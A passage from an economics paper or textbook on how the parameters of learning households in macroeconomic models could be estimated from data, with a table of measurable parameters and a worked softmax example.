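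Assuming that tastes stay the same over time also helps. If spending really matters only a fifth as much to household B when it is unemployed, then B should put off spending until it finds work, and A should not. Yonghong An, Yingyao Hu and Ruli Xiao (2021) showed that, with restrictions like this, dynamic discrete choice models can recover beliefs and preferences together. They applied their method to American women's decisions about whether to work, and the estimated beliefs about income differed clearly from rational expectations. The estimates are only as reliable as the restrictions, but researchers can at least debate those openly.

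### Calibrating a macroeconomic learner

The parameters of learning households in macroeconomic models have almost never been estimated in any of these ways. Because the right level of exploration depends on the problem, Shi reports results for more than one level. In the monetary experiment, the less exploratory household ends up with 0.6 per cent less wealth after the change of policy. Without data on how much people explore, a reader can't tell which result to expect, or whether either is approximately right.

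Rational-expectations models also borrow numbers, such as the discount factor, from other studies, but a learner has more parameters than a rational household, so setting them takes more evidence. Borrowing is easier to defend in a model that only illustrates a mechanism. If households that have lost jobs spend less at every reasonable learning rate, the model can show the direction of the effect without calibration, though not its size.

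Most of the parameters are measurable, provided that the data come from the decision in question.

| Parameter | Data that could fix it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | Expectations and choices of people entering their first job or buying their first shares | Parents and friends have already influenced them |
| Learning rate | How the same people's choices change after the first, second and third similar event | Job losses are rare, and also change wealth |
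| Choice randomness | The same person facing the same choice twice | People remember their first answer |
| Exploration | The same choice with few or many later chances to use the information | Hard to arrange outside a laboratory |
| Weight on what other options paid | Showing some investors the returns on assets they don't own | The returns may also change their forecasts |
| Memory | Whether the order of past events matters, and whether reminders change behaviour | Needs long individual histories |

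Repeated choices are the easiest of these to collect. If people who face the same choice twice give the same answer 80 per cent of the time, and each answer is an independent softmax draw, then the probability $p$ of choosing the better option satisfies $p^2+(1-p)^2=0.8$, so $p$ is 0.89. The gap in value between the options must then be about twice $\delta$, so a researcher who knows the gap can work out $\delta$. Repeated choices don't show whether the less common answers were mistakes or experiments, which is why exploration needs its own row. People should experiment more when they have many choices left, but they have no reason to make more mistakes.

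The table leaves out settings that only serve the computation, such as network size, because no survey could measure them. If these settings change the results, better data won't fix the model, and the modeller has to find a learning rule that depends on them less.
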